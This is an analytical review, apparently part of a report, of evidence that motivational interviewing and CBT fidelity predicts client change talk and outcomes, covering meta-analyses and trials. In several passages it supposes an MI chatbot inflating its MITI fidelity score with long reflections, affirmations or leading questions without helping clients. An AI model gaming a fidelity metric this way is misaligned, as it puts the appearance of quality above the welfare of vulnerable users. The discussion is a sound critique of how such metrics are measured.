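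Pillai and colleagues had only transcripts, so their models had no information about the therapist's tone, which MITI raters often need to tell a confrontation from a reflection. Text chatbots avoid this problem because the user sees the same words as the rater. But if a language model does the rating, it might give higher scores to the long, polished replies that language models tend to write. Comparing its ratings with people's ratings of human therapists' sessions would not reveal this bias, so the comparison has to include the chatbot's own conversations.

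### When "yeah" is the best reply

Suppose the woman tells a human counsellor, "I poured the last bottle away on Sunday," then stops and seems to be deciding whether to go on. The counsellor says "Yeah" and waits. After a while she adds, "I don't want my daughter to be the one who finds the next one." That is strong change talk, and a clever reflection might have interrupted it. In the MITI, "yeah" counts as a facilitative remark, like "okay" or "good", and receives no code.

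An uncoded remark doesn't lower the percentage of complex reflections or the ratio of reflections to questions, because it isn't counted in either. Moyers and colleagues also recognise that the tallies miss some excellent practice, and they let raters credit it in the global ratings. For example, a rater who noticed how well the counsellor's patience worked could give a higher rating for partnership or empathy.

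Trying to raise the score might make a session worse for the client. Suppose the counsellor in the worked example, who asked 10 questions and gave 15 reflections, had also said "yeah" at five moments like this one. Replacing each "yeah" with a complex reflection would raise the percentage of complex reflections from 60% to 70% and the ratio of reflections to questions from 1.5 to 2, which would move the ratio from fair to good even if the client would have been better off with the silence.

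A developer who refines a prompt to maximise MITI scores would push a chatbot toward longer replies. In the real clinical sessions that Jha and colleagues recorded, the psychiatrist's median utterance was 7 words long. The three language models that wrote alternative replies to the same clients had medians of 27 to about 46 words. Jha and colleagues penalised length when they ranked therapists, which reduces the incentive to say too much, but the penalty is the same for a well-timed "yeah" and an inattentive one. The MISC could help because its raters code every utterance in order. With enough sessions, researchers could see whether clients offer more change talk after a "yeah" or after a reflection.

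## From therapist behaviour to change talk to outcome in motivational interviewing

For more than twenty years, researchers have coded MI sessions, often utterance by utterance, to find out why MI works. The first two premises of the argument for measuring fidelity first are that MI-adherent behaviour causes clients to produce more change talk, and that change talk predicts clinical improvement. The research supports a modest version of the first premise. The second is wrong as worded, although a related claim about sustain talk has decent support.

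### The technical and relational hypotheses

MI grew out of an unexpected result in a trial of a different treatment. The psychologist William Miller had trained nine counsellors in behaviour therapy for problem drinkers and in empathic listening, and three supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. Counsellors' empathy accounted for two-thirds of the variance in clients' drinking six months later (r = 0.82), and mattered far more than which version of the behavioural treatment clients received. Nine counsellors are too few for a precise figure, but the finding led Miller to focus on how counsellors talk. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) recounts this history and proposes a theory with two parts.

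The technical hypothesis has two links, which researchers call path a and path b. In path a, a counsellor who uses MI techniques well brings out more change talk and less sustain talk. In path b, clients who speak more for change and less against it go on to change their behaviour.

The relational hypothesis is that empathy and "MI spirit" promote change in their own right. MI spirit means working with clients as partners, drawing out their own motivation and respecting their right to decide. Miller and Rose treat the two hypotheses as compatible and expect a good relationship to increase change talk as well.

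Suppose the woman who wants to drink less talks to an MI chatbot and has cut down by spring. Under the technical hypothesis, the chatbot's reflections led her to talk about her Saturdays with the children, and that talk led her to cut down. Under the relational hypothesis, she cut down because she felt understood and free to choose, and might have done so without ever voicing a reason to change.

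### Two meta-analyses of the chain

*The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 studies with 1,004 clients. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of whom drank heavily or used drugs and had not sought treatment. For the second meta-analysis, the team asked the original researchers for raw correlations and got them for 34 of the 36 samples, so unpublished null results are less likely to be missing.

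In the table, MI-consistent remarks include open questions, reflections and affirmations, and MI-inconsistent remarks include confrontations, warnings and unsolicited advice. A positive correlation with improvement means clients did better, so some signs differ from those in the papers.

| Correlation between | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent remarks and change talk (counts) | 0.26 | 0.55 |
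| MI-consistent remarks and sustain talk (counts) | 0.10, not significant | 0.40 |
| MI-inconsistent remarks and change talk (counts) | −0.17 | Not significant |
| MI-inconsistent remarks and sustain talk (counts) | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Share of remarks that are MI-consistent and share of change talk | – | 0.11 |
| Share of reflections that are complex and share of change talk | – | 0.05 |
| Reflection-to-question ratio and share of change talk | – | 0.03, not significant |
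| Change talk (count) and improvement | 0.06, not significant | About 0 |
| Sustain talk (count) and improvement | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Balance of change and sustain talk and improvement | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Empathy and improvement | – | 0.04, not significant |
| MI spirit and improvement | – | 0.04, not significant |

The two largest correlations, 0.55 and 0.40, are also the most misleading, because they come from raw counts. Sessions ranged from 15 minutes to two hours, and longer sessions contain more of every kind of remark. Suppose a counsellor makes 20 MI-consistent remarks in a short session, and the client makes 10 statements in favour of change (change talk) and 10 against it (sustain talk). In a session three times as long, the counts are 60, 30 and 30. Across such sessions, MI-consistent remarks correlate perfectly with both change talk and sustain talk, even though change talk is always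 half of the client's statements. Differences in how much clients talk have the same effect even when every session lasts an hour.

Magill and colleagues accept that session length may explain part of the size of these correlations, but they do not accept that the correlations are merely an artefact. They argue that MI explores both sides of a client's ambivalence, so it should bring out some sustain talk too. This is plausible, but it departs from the original hypothesis that good MI reduces sustain talk.

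Shares are a fairer test because they remove the effect of session length. The correlation between the share of MI-consistent remarks and the share of change talk was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). Of every 100 sessions in the top half for MI consistency, 53 or 54 were therefore in the top half for change talk. Correlations in the individual studies ranged from −0.28 in one group of 91 students to 0.34 in a sample of problem drinkers.

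Two of the MITI's four thresholds are for complex reflections and the reflection-to-question ratio, the measures on which language models tend to score highest. Neither correlates strongly with client speech. The correlation for complex reflections is 0.05, which amounts to a quarter of 1% of the variance, though Magill and colleagues take it as a sign of the skill's "unique and important contribution". The correlation for the ratio is 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

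One likely reason is that neither measure depends on what the counsellor reflects. "Wine is the one part of the day that belongs to you" is a complex reflection of sustain talk, but it raises both scores as much as a complex reflection about Saturday mornings does.

### Experiments on how counsellors talk

A correlation across sessions also doesn't show whether the counsellor is influencing the client or the client is influencing the counsellor. A counsellor can reflect change talk only after the client has offered some, so a motivated client raises the counsellor's score. Miller and Rose describe an analysis of 38 sessions from Project MATCH, a large American alcohol trial, in which the influence seemed to go both ways. MI-consistent remarks tended to precede change talk, and change talk made further MI-consistent remarks more likely.

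Researchers can partly avoid this problem by looking only at what the client says right after the therapist speaks. In the 2014 meta-analysis, Magill and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.09 between MI-consistent remarks and change talk in studies that used this method, compared with 0.52 in studies that correlated totals for whole sessions.

Experiments give better evidence about whether therapist behaviour influences change talk or the reverse. In a 1993 trial that Miller and Rose describe, Miller's team randomly assigned problem drinkers to hear their assessment results in one of two styles. In one, counsellors argued for change and confronted resistance. In the other, the same counsellors listened reflectively and drew out clients' own concerns. Clients in the second group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as those in the first.

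In *Chasing change talk*, Glynn and Moyers (2010) had nine trainee psychologists alternate between two approaches while talking with 47 students who were concerned about their drinking. For part of each session, the trainees drew out change talk and responded to it. For the rest, they did a functional analysis, which examines what triggers the drinking and what follows from it, and gave change talk no special response. The share of change talk was much higher when the trainees were trying to evoke it (d = 1.19). Every student went through both conditions, so the result can't be due to some students being keener to change than others. Some of the difference may come from the comparison condition, though, since asking people what they get out of drinking invites sustain talk.

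Training studies also link therapist skill to client change talk. In a randomised trial of 140 clinicians, those who received feedback on their recordings or personal coaching became more skilled than those who had only attended a workshop, and their clients voiced more change talk. In an earlier study of a workshop alone, clinicians came away convinced that they had learned MI, but their practice changed little and their clients' speech did not change. Miller and Rose add that clinicians' opinions of their own MI skill are unrelated to trained coders' ratings, so a clinician's confidence cannot replace a fidelity score.

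These experiments support the first premise for MI as a whole. They compare MI with arguing, functional analysis or less skilled MI, so they don't show that every technique that raises a MITI score brings out change talk. Dobber, Latour and colleagues (2020), in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, give some reason to doubt that every technique does. They coded 66 sessions with 14 Dutch patients with schizophrenia who had stopped taking their medication and relapsed. Change talk followed about 70% of the therapists' questions and reflections about taking medication, but only about 6% of remarks such as affirmations and statements that the patient was in control, both of which the MITI counts as MI-adherent.

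However, people usually answer a compliment with thanks, and an affirmation might help ten minutes later, which a study that looks only at the next utterance would miss. The therapists were also new to MI, and the patients were unusually ill. Still, a chatbot could get a lot of credit on a fidelity measure for affirming people without making change talk any more likely.

Dobber and colleagues also found that therapists who set out to elicit change talk succeeded in 60 of 61 instances, but the researchers saw patients arguing themselves into changing in only 12. They gave no credit for poor or artificial change talk, such as agreement with "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" If such answers were counted, a chatbot that asked enough leading questions would score highly.

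### What clients say and what they do later

Jha and colleagues cite the 2014 meta-analysis for the claim that change talk predicts improvement, but its pooled correlation for change talk alone was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.21. That interval was wide enough to include a modest link. By 2018, with more data, the estimate was almost exactly zero, give or take 0.06, which ruled out all but a very weak link.

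Sustain talk predicts outcome better than change talk does. The 2018 correlation of −0.19 means that about 56 of every 100 clients in the top half for sustain talk were in the bottom half for improvement. The studies were consistent enough that the pooled estimate didn't depend on any one of them. Apodaca, Borsari and colleagues (2012), in *Sustain Talk Predicts Poorer Outcomes among Mandated College Student Drinkers*, found the same association in students whose colleges had ordered them to attend. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* (2019) reports it for a drinking treatment in Goa, India.

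The balance between the two kinds of talk also predicts improvement. If two clients each give 20 reasons to cut down on drinking, but one gives 5 reasons to continue and the other gives 20, their balances are 80% and 50%. Magill and colleagues recommend using this balance, but at 0.16 it predicts no better than sustain talk alone, so most of its predictive value probably comes from sustain talk.

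Romano and Peters read the evidence more favourably in *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (2014), a narrative review of 37 studies. They concluded that client language in favour of change was consistently related to good outcomes, but they relied on results that researchers had chosen to report. I would expect this to make the link look stronger than it does in raw correlations from nearly every team, so the pooled figures deserve more weight.

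Rating how strongly clients commit to change may be more useful than counting their change talk. In a trial of MI, Miller's team had found no link between the amount of change talk and later drug use, so the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein recoded the tapes. He separated statements of commitment from statements of desire, ability, reasons and need, and rated the strength of each statement. Clients whose commitment grew stronger over the session, especially towards its end, were more likely to stay off drugs in the following year.

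Miller and Rose present this as a discovery that they had been measuring the wrong thing in the wrong part of the session. A sceptic would answer that anyone who tries enough measures, scales and time windows will eventually find one that predicts the outcome. Later studies partly support both views. Commitment predicted outcomes a year later among problem gamblers. But *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (2014) describes a study of homeless adolescents in which reasons for change predicted less substance use and commitment did not. In a Swiss emergency department, statements of ability predicted less drinking.

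Amrhein's recoding also revealed a problem with using fidelity to a manual as a measure of quality. The therapists were following a manual, written by Miller, that told them to present the client's assessment results partway through the session and to ask for a commitment to a plan at the end. Among clients who did badly, commitment fell at both points. Miller and Rose think that these clients were not ready and that a skilled MI counsellor would have noticed and held back, but the manual required the therapist to continue. These sessions would have received full marks for adherence on a checklist of the manual's steps, even though following the manual may have done harm.

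The findings better support designing a chatbot to avoid provoking sustain talk than to steer the conversation away from it. Confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice are associated with more sustain talk in both meta-analyses, and the 1993 trial suggests that a confrontational style causes it. Yet the MITI has no threshold for these behaviours. A chatbot could also reduce sustain talk by changing the subject whenever the woman says that wine is how she switches off, but she would still have that reason to drink. Magill and colleagues warn against avoiding sustain talk on similar grounds.

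### Multiplying the two links

If fidelity improves outcomes by way of client speech, the strength of the whole chain depends on both links. Multiplying the 2018 correlations for shares gives a rough estimate:

0.11 × 0.16 = 0.018

Squaring the indirect effect of MI consistency through change talk gives about 0.03% of the variance in outcome. Of every 100 clients whose counsellors were in the top half for MI consistency, between 50 and 51 would be in the top half for improvement through this route. For complex reflections, the indirect effect is 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008.

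The product of the two correlations is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. It equals the indirect association only if both relationships are linear and counsellor behaviour has no separate connection with outcome that distorts the second correlation. The two correlations also come from overlapping but different sets of studies. If studies with a stronger first correlation also tend to have a stronger second one, multiplying the averages understates the indirect association. Confounding could make the product too large, since clients who were already prepared to change may both speak in favour of change and drink less later.

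Coding errors pull correlations towards zero. If every measure had a reliability of 0.6, the corrected correlations would be 0.18 and 0.27, and their product would be 0.05. That is nearly three times the uncorrected product but still very small.

The narrow range of counsellors matters more. Most worked in clinical trials, with training and supervision, and their average empathy rating was 4.3 out of 5. If all counsellors were equally good, fidelity could not correlate with anything, however much MI helped. The product therefore estimates how much one could learn about a client's prospects, through change talk, from knowing that one trained counsellor's session was more MI-consistent than another's. It does not estimate the benefit of MI over no treatment. Chatbots may differ more than these counsellors did, and a very bad one could stand out more than any of the counsellors could.

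The same limitation weakens the result for the relational hypothesis. In the 2018 meta-analysis, empathy and MI spirit had almost no correlation with improvement, far below the 0.82 that set Miller thinking. But only two or three of the studies had average ratings below "good", so the analysis could show little about what happens when empathy is poor. Magill and colleagues recommend testing the hypothesis in ordinary clinics instead of trials.

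### Which counsellors and which clients

The chain may be stronger under some conditions than others. In *Under what conditions?* (2016), Gaume and colleagues coded 174 sessions with heavy-drinking young Swiss men who had not asked for treatment. They averaged the strength of each man's change talk and measured his drinking three months later. In an earlier abstract, Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013) described the outcome as a combination of drinking days, drinks per drinking day and binges.

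Stronger change talk predicted less drinking, even after adjustment for how much the men drank at the start. Overall, though, counsellors' MI-consistent behaviour did not predict stronger change talk. The full chain from counsellor behaviour to change talk to drinking appeared only when counsellors had more experience of MI and when the men had more severe alcohol problems.

This makes sense, because experienced counsellors probably choose better moments for a reflection, and moderate drinkers have fewer reasons to change for a counsellor to draw out. The Goa trial is also consistent with this. Its counsellors had little experience, its drinkers had less severe problems, and change talk did not predict their drinking. But Gaume and colleagues tested four possible conditions in one sample, so their finding may be due to chance.

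In 2018, Magill and colleagues looked for similar patterns without much success. The correlation between the balance of client speech and improvement was about the same whether or not people had sought treatment. They also divided the studies by counsellors' empathy and MI spirit. In 12 of the 20 subgroups, the remaining variation between studies in the first link was not statistically significant, and they misreport this 60% as the share of variation explained. Several of those subgroups contained only two or three studies, too few to detect much variation, and the average correlations were similar across subgroups.

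### Whether change talk is a cause or a sign

Even a strong correlation between client speech and later drinking would not show that the speech causes the change. Miller and Rose raise this doubt themselves, remarking that chanting "I will change" a hundred times is unlikely to work. They suggest that the change may come from a private decision, and that commitment language is an outward sign of it, as a ring is a sign that a couple has decided to marry. The woman may have decided on Sunday morning, before she opened the app. If so, her change talk that evening would predict her drinking, but coaxing the same words out of someone who had not decided would not change that person's drinking.

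To find out whether change talk causes behaviour change or is only a sign of it, researchers have to alter the amount of change talk and see whether behaviour changes too. Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2012, *Motivational Interviewing*) tried this in a dismantling trial, which removes a supposedly active ingredient from a treatment. They randomly assigned 89 problem drinkers who were seeking treatment to full MI, to a "spirit-only" version with the warmth and reflective listening but no attempt to evoke change talk, or to changing on their own.

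The researchers coded the first two of four sessions and found high fidelity overall. Change talk rose more in full MI than in the spirit-only version, as intended. Over eight weeks, drinking fell substantially and by the same amount in all three groups. In an unplanned analysis, full MI reduced drinking faster, and change talk accounted for its advantage over the spirit-only version in the week after the first session.

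The group then repeated the trial with 139 drinkers, comparing the two versions of MI with what the Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use* describes as brief advice without therapy. Again, all three groups drank less and none did better than the others. When the researchers combined the trials, people who started out confident that they could resist heavy drinking drank more with full MI than with the spirit-only version. Perhaps exploring their ambivalence unsettled them, but confidence was one of five characteristics the researchers tested, so the result may be due to chance.

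These results don't support the technical hypothesis, but the trials were too small to refute it. If removing evocation lowered the share of change talk by 1.19 standard deviations, as in Glynn and Moyers' experiment, and the share's correlation of 0.16 with improvement were entirely causal, the expected difference in outcome would be 1.19 × 0.16, or 0.19 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, whereas the first trial had about 30 and the second about 46.

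The lack of any difference from no therapy is harder to explain away, and it limits what we can learn from the trials about which ingredients of MI matter. If full MI had no measurable benefit in these samples, there was no benefit for evocation to explain. The participants wanted to drink less, had just joined a study and were reporting on their drinking for weeks, which may have been enough for many of them to cut down.

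In a 2001 trial of people with moderately severe drinking problems, four sessions of full MI with personal feedback did reduce heavy drinking more than non-directive counselling. Miller and Rose, who cite the trial, attribute the difference to MI's techniques, but the feedback could also have caused it.

Research since 2020 has not strengthened the causal case. *Core Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing* (DiBlasi, Tafrate and Kassinove, 2022) describes a 2021 trial in which Billingsley and Steinberg randomly assigned 82 smokers with serious mental illness to a session of MI or to education. MI produced more change talk, but change talk did not predict attempts to quit or explain whether people stopped smoking.

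In a dismantling trial by DiBlasi and colleagues, 72 students prone to anger had one session of full MI, spirit-only MI or education about anger, and were then asked to do a daily breathing exercise online. Over the next week, the three groups started the exercise 17, 18 and 12 times respectively, out of a possible 168 per group. Both kinds of MI produced more change talk than education did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Spirit-only MI was meant to leave out the experimenter's efforts to evoke change talk, but coders rated those efforts at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.29 in full MI, so the trial did not really remove the component it set out to test.

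The difficulty comes partly from MI itself. If a client in the spirit-only group says, "I hate who I am when I shout," reflecting the statement reinforces change talk, but the counsellor can't ignore it without failing to listen. DiBlasi discussed this with Morgenstern, who had also encountered the problem, and decided to reflect such statements.

DiBlasi and colleagues suggest testing individual techniques through computer programs or text messages instead, for example by comparing simple reflections with complex ones. People do write change talk to a program. *Engagement With Motivational Interviewing and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Components* (2020) found that users of an online alcohol programme wrote an average of 12.3 passages of change talk and 4.1 of sustain talk. A chatbot could suit such experiments because researchers can randomly vary its replies and check every word it sends.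 It could also reach the hundreds of people per group that the dismantling trials lacked, but researchers would need to follow up participants' drinking as well as measure their change talk and sustain talk.

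## Whether adherence and competence predict outcome in other therapies

Premise 3, that treatment fidelity goes together with efficacy, could be true of therapy in general even though the link through change talk is weak in motivational interviewing. Good technique might help clients in some other way, and CBT gives therapists more definite things to get right or wrong. Researchers have correlated fidelity scores with outcomes in many therapies since the 1980s. Overall, adherence hardly predicts outcome. Competence predicts it weakly, and most clearly in CBT for depression and anxiety.

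### Four meta-analyses

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies. Adherence correlated with improvement at 0.02 and competence at 0.07, and neither estimate differed significantly from zero. Results varied across studies more than chance would explain, so the averages may hide some therapies in which competence matters. *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression* reports that competence correlated with outcome at 0.28 in the five studies of depression.

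*The Relationship between Therapist's Competence and Adherence to Outcome in Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy* (Zarafonitis-Mueller, Kuhr and Bechdolf, 2014) analysed seven studies of CBT alone. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) reports that this analysis found an association of 0.24 between competence and all outcomes, 0.38 between competence and depression, and no significant association for adherence.

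For children and adolescents, the pattern is reversed. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, found a small correlation between adherence and outcome (0.096) and none for competence, mostly in family therapy and CBT for behaviour problems and drug use. Adherence was related to at least one outcome in 24 of the 29 studies that measured it, but the pooled correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Collyer and colleagues left out unpublished work, and they calculate that moderate publication bias would reduce the correlation to 0.07 and severe bias would make it negative.

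Power and colleagues conducted the largest meta-analysis, covering 62 studies of adults in face-to-face therapy. They separated simple analyses, which treat every patient as independent, from multilevel ones, which account for which therapist treated each patient. The distinction matters because some therapists get better results than others for reasons unrelated to the manual. In the table, an asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero.

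| Meta-analysis | Adherence | Competence | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, mostly adults | 0.02 | 0.07 | – |
| Zarafonitis-Mueller and colleagues, CBT | Not significant | 0.24* | – |
| Collyer and colleagues, children and adolescents | 0.10* | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Power and colleagues, simple analyses | 0.06 | 0.17* | 0.15* |
| Power and colleagues, multilevel analyses | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.23* |

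A correlation of 0.17 means that about 55 of every 100 patients whose therapists were in the top half for competence were also in the top half for improvement. It is uncertain whether even this weak association holds in a proper multilevel analysis. The multilevel estimate of 0.03 comes from only 517 patients, and its confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so it is compatible with both a correlation of 0.17 and no correlation.

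Power and colleagues put more emphasis on the correlation of 0.23 for overall fidelity, which they call integrity. I would put little weight on it, because it rests on three samples and has an interval from 0.01 to 0.43. It is also hard to reconcile with the other figures in its row, because adding two scores that correlate with outcome at 0.04 and 0.03 should give a total that correlates at about 0.05 at most. Differentiation, the third part of fidelity, might explain the gap, but Power and colleagues report that studies were inconsistent about measuring it. More likely, those three samples differed from the others in some other way.

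The estimates also vary by condition. In the simple analyses, competence correlated with outcome at 0.34 in treatment for anxiety, but the correlation was negative in treatment for substance use. Power and colleagues warn that some of these differences may be due to chance, because they ran many such comparisons.

### Ordinary clinics and an experiment

Most of these data come from clinical trials or trainees, and results in ordinary care could differ. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) followed 85 patients who had CBT for depression or an anxiety disorder at two public clinics in Stockholm. Each therapist first held a session with an actor playing a patient with panic attacks, and raters scored the therapist's competence. Experts later rated adherence in a recording of each patient's fifth session. Patients improved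 by 0.80 to 1.36 standard deviations, though there was no control group. Neither the competence scores nor the experts' adherence ratings predicted who improved.

Patients and therapists also rated adherence after treatment had ended, and these ratings had two statistically significant links with outcome. Bergvall and colleagues dismiss both as negligible (d = 0.03), but that figure appears to be the effect of a single point on a scale that runs to 104. For a therapist one standard deviation above average, the effect would be roughly a third or a half of a standard deviation in outcome. The links are still poor evidence that adherence affects outcome, because the direction of causation is unclear and the raters already knew how treatment had gone.

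The patients' ratings are more useful as a warning about relying on users to judge fidelity. On a scale from 0 to 4, patients gave their therapists 3.32 for summarising during sessions, while the therapists gave themselves 1.91. The experts, who heard only one session, gave 0.83. Across the whole scale, patients and therapists did not agree (ICC = −0.14). Some of the studies reviewed by Karve and colleagues relied on users' reports of a chatbot's fidelity, and these may be no more reliable.

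The Stockholm study had 23 therapists who treated fewer than four patients each on average, so it could easily have missed a real association. A much larger study by Branson and colleagues, with 43 CBT therapists and 1,247 patients, also found no overall association. But *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* reports that, in that same research, the most competent tenth of therapists had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst.

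An experiment can test causation more directly than these correlations can. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* (Maaß, Witthöft and colleagues, 2025) describes a German trial that randomly assigned trainee CBT therapists to receive written feedback on their competence either during treatment or only after it. Feedback during treatment raised therapists' competence scores, but their depressed patients improved no more than the other group's patients.

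This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that greater competence improves outcomes. The raters knew which therapists had received feedback, so they may have overestimated the gain in competence. The trial was also far too small, with 114 patients. If feedback raised competence by half a standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.17 between competence and outcome were entirely causal, patients in the feedback group would improve by an extra 0.085 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 2,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

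### Why the correlations might be misleading

The narrow range of skill among trial therapists may have weakened the correlations for MI, and it is a problem in other therapies too. In *Comparison of Disorder-Specific Group CBT and Generic Group CBT in Treating Adolescents*, the average adherence scores in the two treatment groups were 5.36 and 5.61 out of 6, with standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.29. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, every therapist's average score was above the minimum for adequate therapy.

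Suppose each extra point of adherence improves a patient's outcome by 2 points, and everything else that affects the outcome has a combined standard deviation of 6 points. The correlation between adherence and outcome then depends on how much therapists differ in adherence.

| | Ordinary clinics | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of adherence | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Variation in outcome due to adherence | 3.0 | 0.9 |
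| Variation due to everything else | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Correlation of adherence with outcome | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The correlation is the variation due to adherence divided by the total variation, which is 3/√(3² + 6²) = 0.45 in the clinics and 0.9/√(0.9² + 6²) = 0.15 in the trial. Adherence is equally important in both places, but the trial would probably report no significant association. With 90 patients, the average in the studies that Power and colleagues pooled, a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 to be significant.

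If this restricted range is the main problem, correlations should be stronger in ordinary care, as Power and colleagues expect. The results from Stockholm and from Branson's group offer little support for this so far. Restricted range also fails to explain the results of one of the trials for which researchers have proposed it. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (2012), Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues had raters score 34 patients' sessions, while other assessors, who did not know which patients had been treated, judged improvement. Competence predicted improvement very strongly (standardised coefficient 0.79), but adherence hardly predicted it at all (0.02). Ginzburg and colleagues suggest that adherence may have varied too little, but it varied more than competence did on scales with the same range (standard deviations of 0.85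 and 0.52), and raters agreed about equally well on both.

Therapists also adapt to their clients. A therapist might follow the manual closely with a cheerful client who would have recovered anyway, and put it aside with one who is in despair. Adherence would then correlate with improvement even if it did no good. Or the therapist might try every technique in the manual on a client who is stuck and use fewer with one who is doing well, which would make useful techniques look ineffective. In the German trial, patients who were generally more open and friendly in sessions had therapists with higher competence ratings. Maaß and colleagues think raters may partly be mistaking a difficult patient for a poor therapist.

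Having every therapist treat the same actor, as in Stockholm, removes the client's influence on the score, but the little research there is suggests that performance with an actor is only weakly related to performance with real patients. A better test, though one that would need many therapists, would be to randomly assign clients to therapists and compare the therapists' average scores with their clients' average outcomes. Caseloads would then differ in difficulty only by chance.

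A correlation also measures only straight-line relationships. If clients improved by 2 points with low adherence, 8 with moderate and 2 with high, the correlation would be zero even though adherence mattered a great deal. Power and colleagues cite a study of drug counselling in which moderate adherence gave the best outcomes, perhaps because therapists who follow a manual rigidly neglect what the client needs. Bergvall and colleagues looked for such a curve in their data and found none. Adherence may instead help only up to a point, which a review cited by Collyer and colleagues put at around 60% to 80% of the programme. To tell these two patterns apart, researchers need therapists with low, moderate and high scores, because outcomes at high adherence would get worse in the first and level off in the second. Branson's group found differences only at the extremes, which fits neither pattern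 exactly but does suggest that very poor therapists are worth identifying.

Total adherence scores can also hide opposite effects. Collyer and colleagues describe a study of group counselling for young people in which encouragement and challenging the participants both counted as adherence, but encouragement improved anxiety while challenging made aggression worse.

Early improvement can make a therapist look skilful, which would inflate the correlation. A patient who feels better after three weeks does the homework and reports back on it, which makes the therapist's job easier, and a rater who hears session 12 gives high marks. When studies had rated fidelity several times, Power and colleagues used the rating nearest the end of treatment, which is the most exposed to this problem. Researchers can reduce the problem by rating an early session and predicting only the improvement after it.

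Finally, researchers usually rate only a small part of the therapy. Ginzburg and colleagues' raters scored 12.5% of the sessions, and Bergvall and colleagues' experts heard one session from each treatment, when the median treatment had 18.5. In the study by Pillai and colleagues, supervisors scored 30 of 318 recordings. If therapists vary from session to session, one session is a noisy measure of the whole treatment. Suppose the scores of any two sessions from the same treatment correlate at 0.4, and the true correlation between fidelity and outcome is 0.30. The expected correlation between rated fidelity and outcome would then be 0.19 if raters scored one session per treatment and 0.26 if they scored four.

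Power and colleagues tested whether studies that rated a larger share of sessions found stronger correlations. They report no significant effect, but the studies also differed in many other ways. Rating every session of the same treatments would be a more convincing test, and language models are making this affordable. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used them to rate 1,573 sessions, though they studied what makes clients open up rather than whether they recover.

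Restricted range and sparse ratings make correlations too weak, and early improvement makes them too strong. Adaptation to clients could bias them in either direction. The true effect of fidelity could therefore be smaller or larger than the published correlations.

### Relationship, expectation and technique

The psychologist Bruce Wampold and other defenders of the common-factors position explain the weak correlations more simply. They argue that specific techniques do not matter very much. In their view, different therapies work mainly through shared features, such as a good relationship with the therapist and a convincing explanation that leads the client to expect improvement. A therapist who follows the manual too closely may even damage that relationship.

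*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) cites Wampold's estimates of how much therapists' technique affects outcome, which are 0.14 standard deviations for competence and 0.04 for adherence. These convert to correlations of 0.07 and 0.02, the same as Webb and colleagues found, so both sets of figures almost certainly come from the same evidence. Flückiger and colleagues found a larger correlation, 0.28, between the alliance and outcome.

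Further support comes from trials that compare a treatment with a version that has more or fewer components. In 2001, Ahn and Wampold pooled such trials, found no difference in outcome, and concluded that common factors account for therapeutic change. Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*, pooled more than three times as many studies. Removing a component still made no significant difference, but adding one brought a small benefit for the problem it targeted.

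Defenders of specific techniques reply that common factors also have small effects. Power and colleagues point out that their highest multilevel estimate for fidelity, 0.23, corresponds to 5.3% of the variance in outcome, compared with 7.7% for the alliance and 1.4% for how credible clients find the treatment. Competence in treating anxiety accounts for 11.6%. The comparison does show that nothing in psychotherapy research predicts outcome very well. But the 5.3% comes from the three samples discussed above, while the alliance estimate comes from 295 samples. If Power and colleagues had used their multilevel estimate for competence instead, the share would have been 0.1%.

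*Does technique matter?* (2024) reports a more solid figure. Across 13 studies, clients of therapists who used more techniques had better outcomes (r = 0.19). But those studies used measures that cover techniques from several schools of therapy, so a therapist could score highly by combining techniques from three of them. The finding therefore supports using techniques, but it isn't evidence for keeping to one manual.

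The argument is hard to settle with fidelity scores because competence scales include common factors such as understanding and collaboration, and a therapist who is good at those will probably have a good alliance. Webb and colleagues found a weaker correlation between competence and outcome in studies that adjusted for the alliance, as one would expect if the relationship produced part of the benefit credited to competence. Adherence is closer to a pure measure of technique, and it predicts outcome worst, which counts in favour of the common-factors position.

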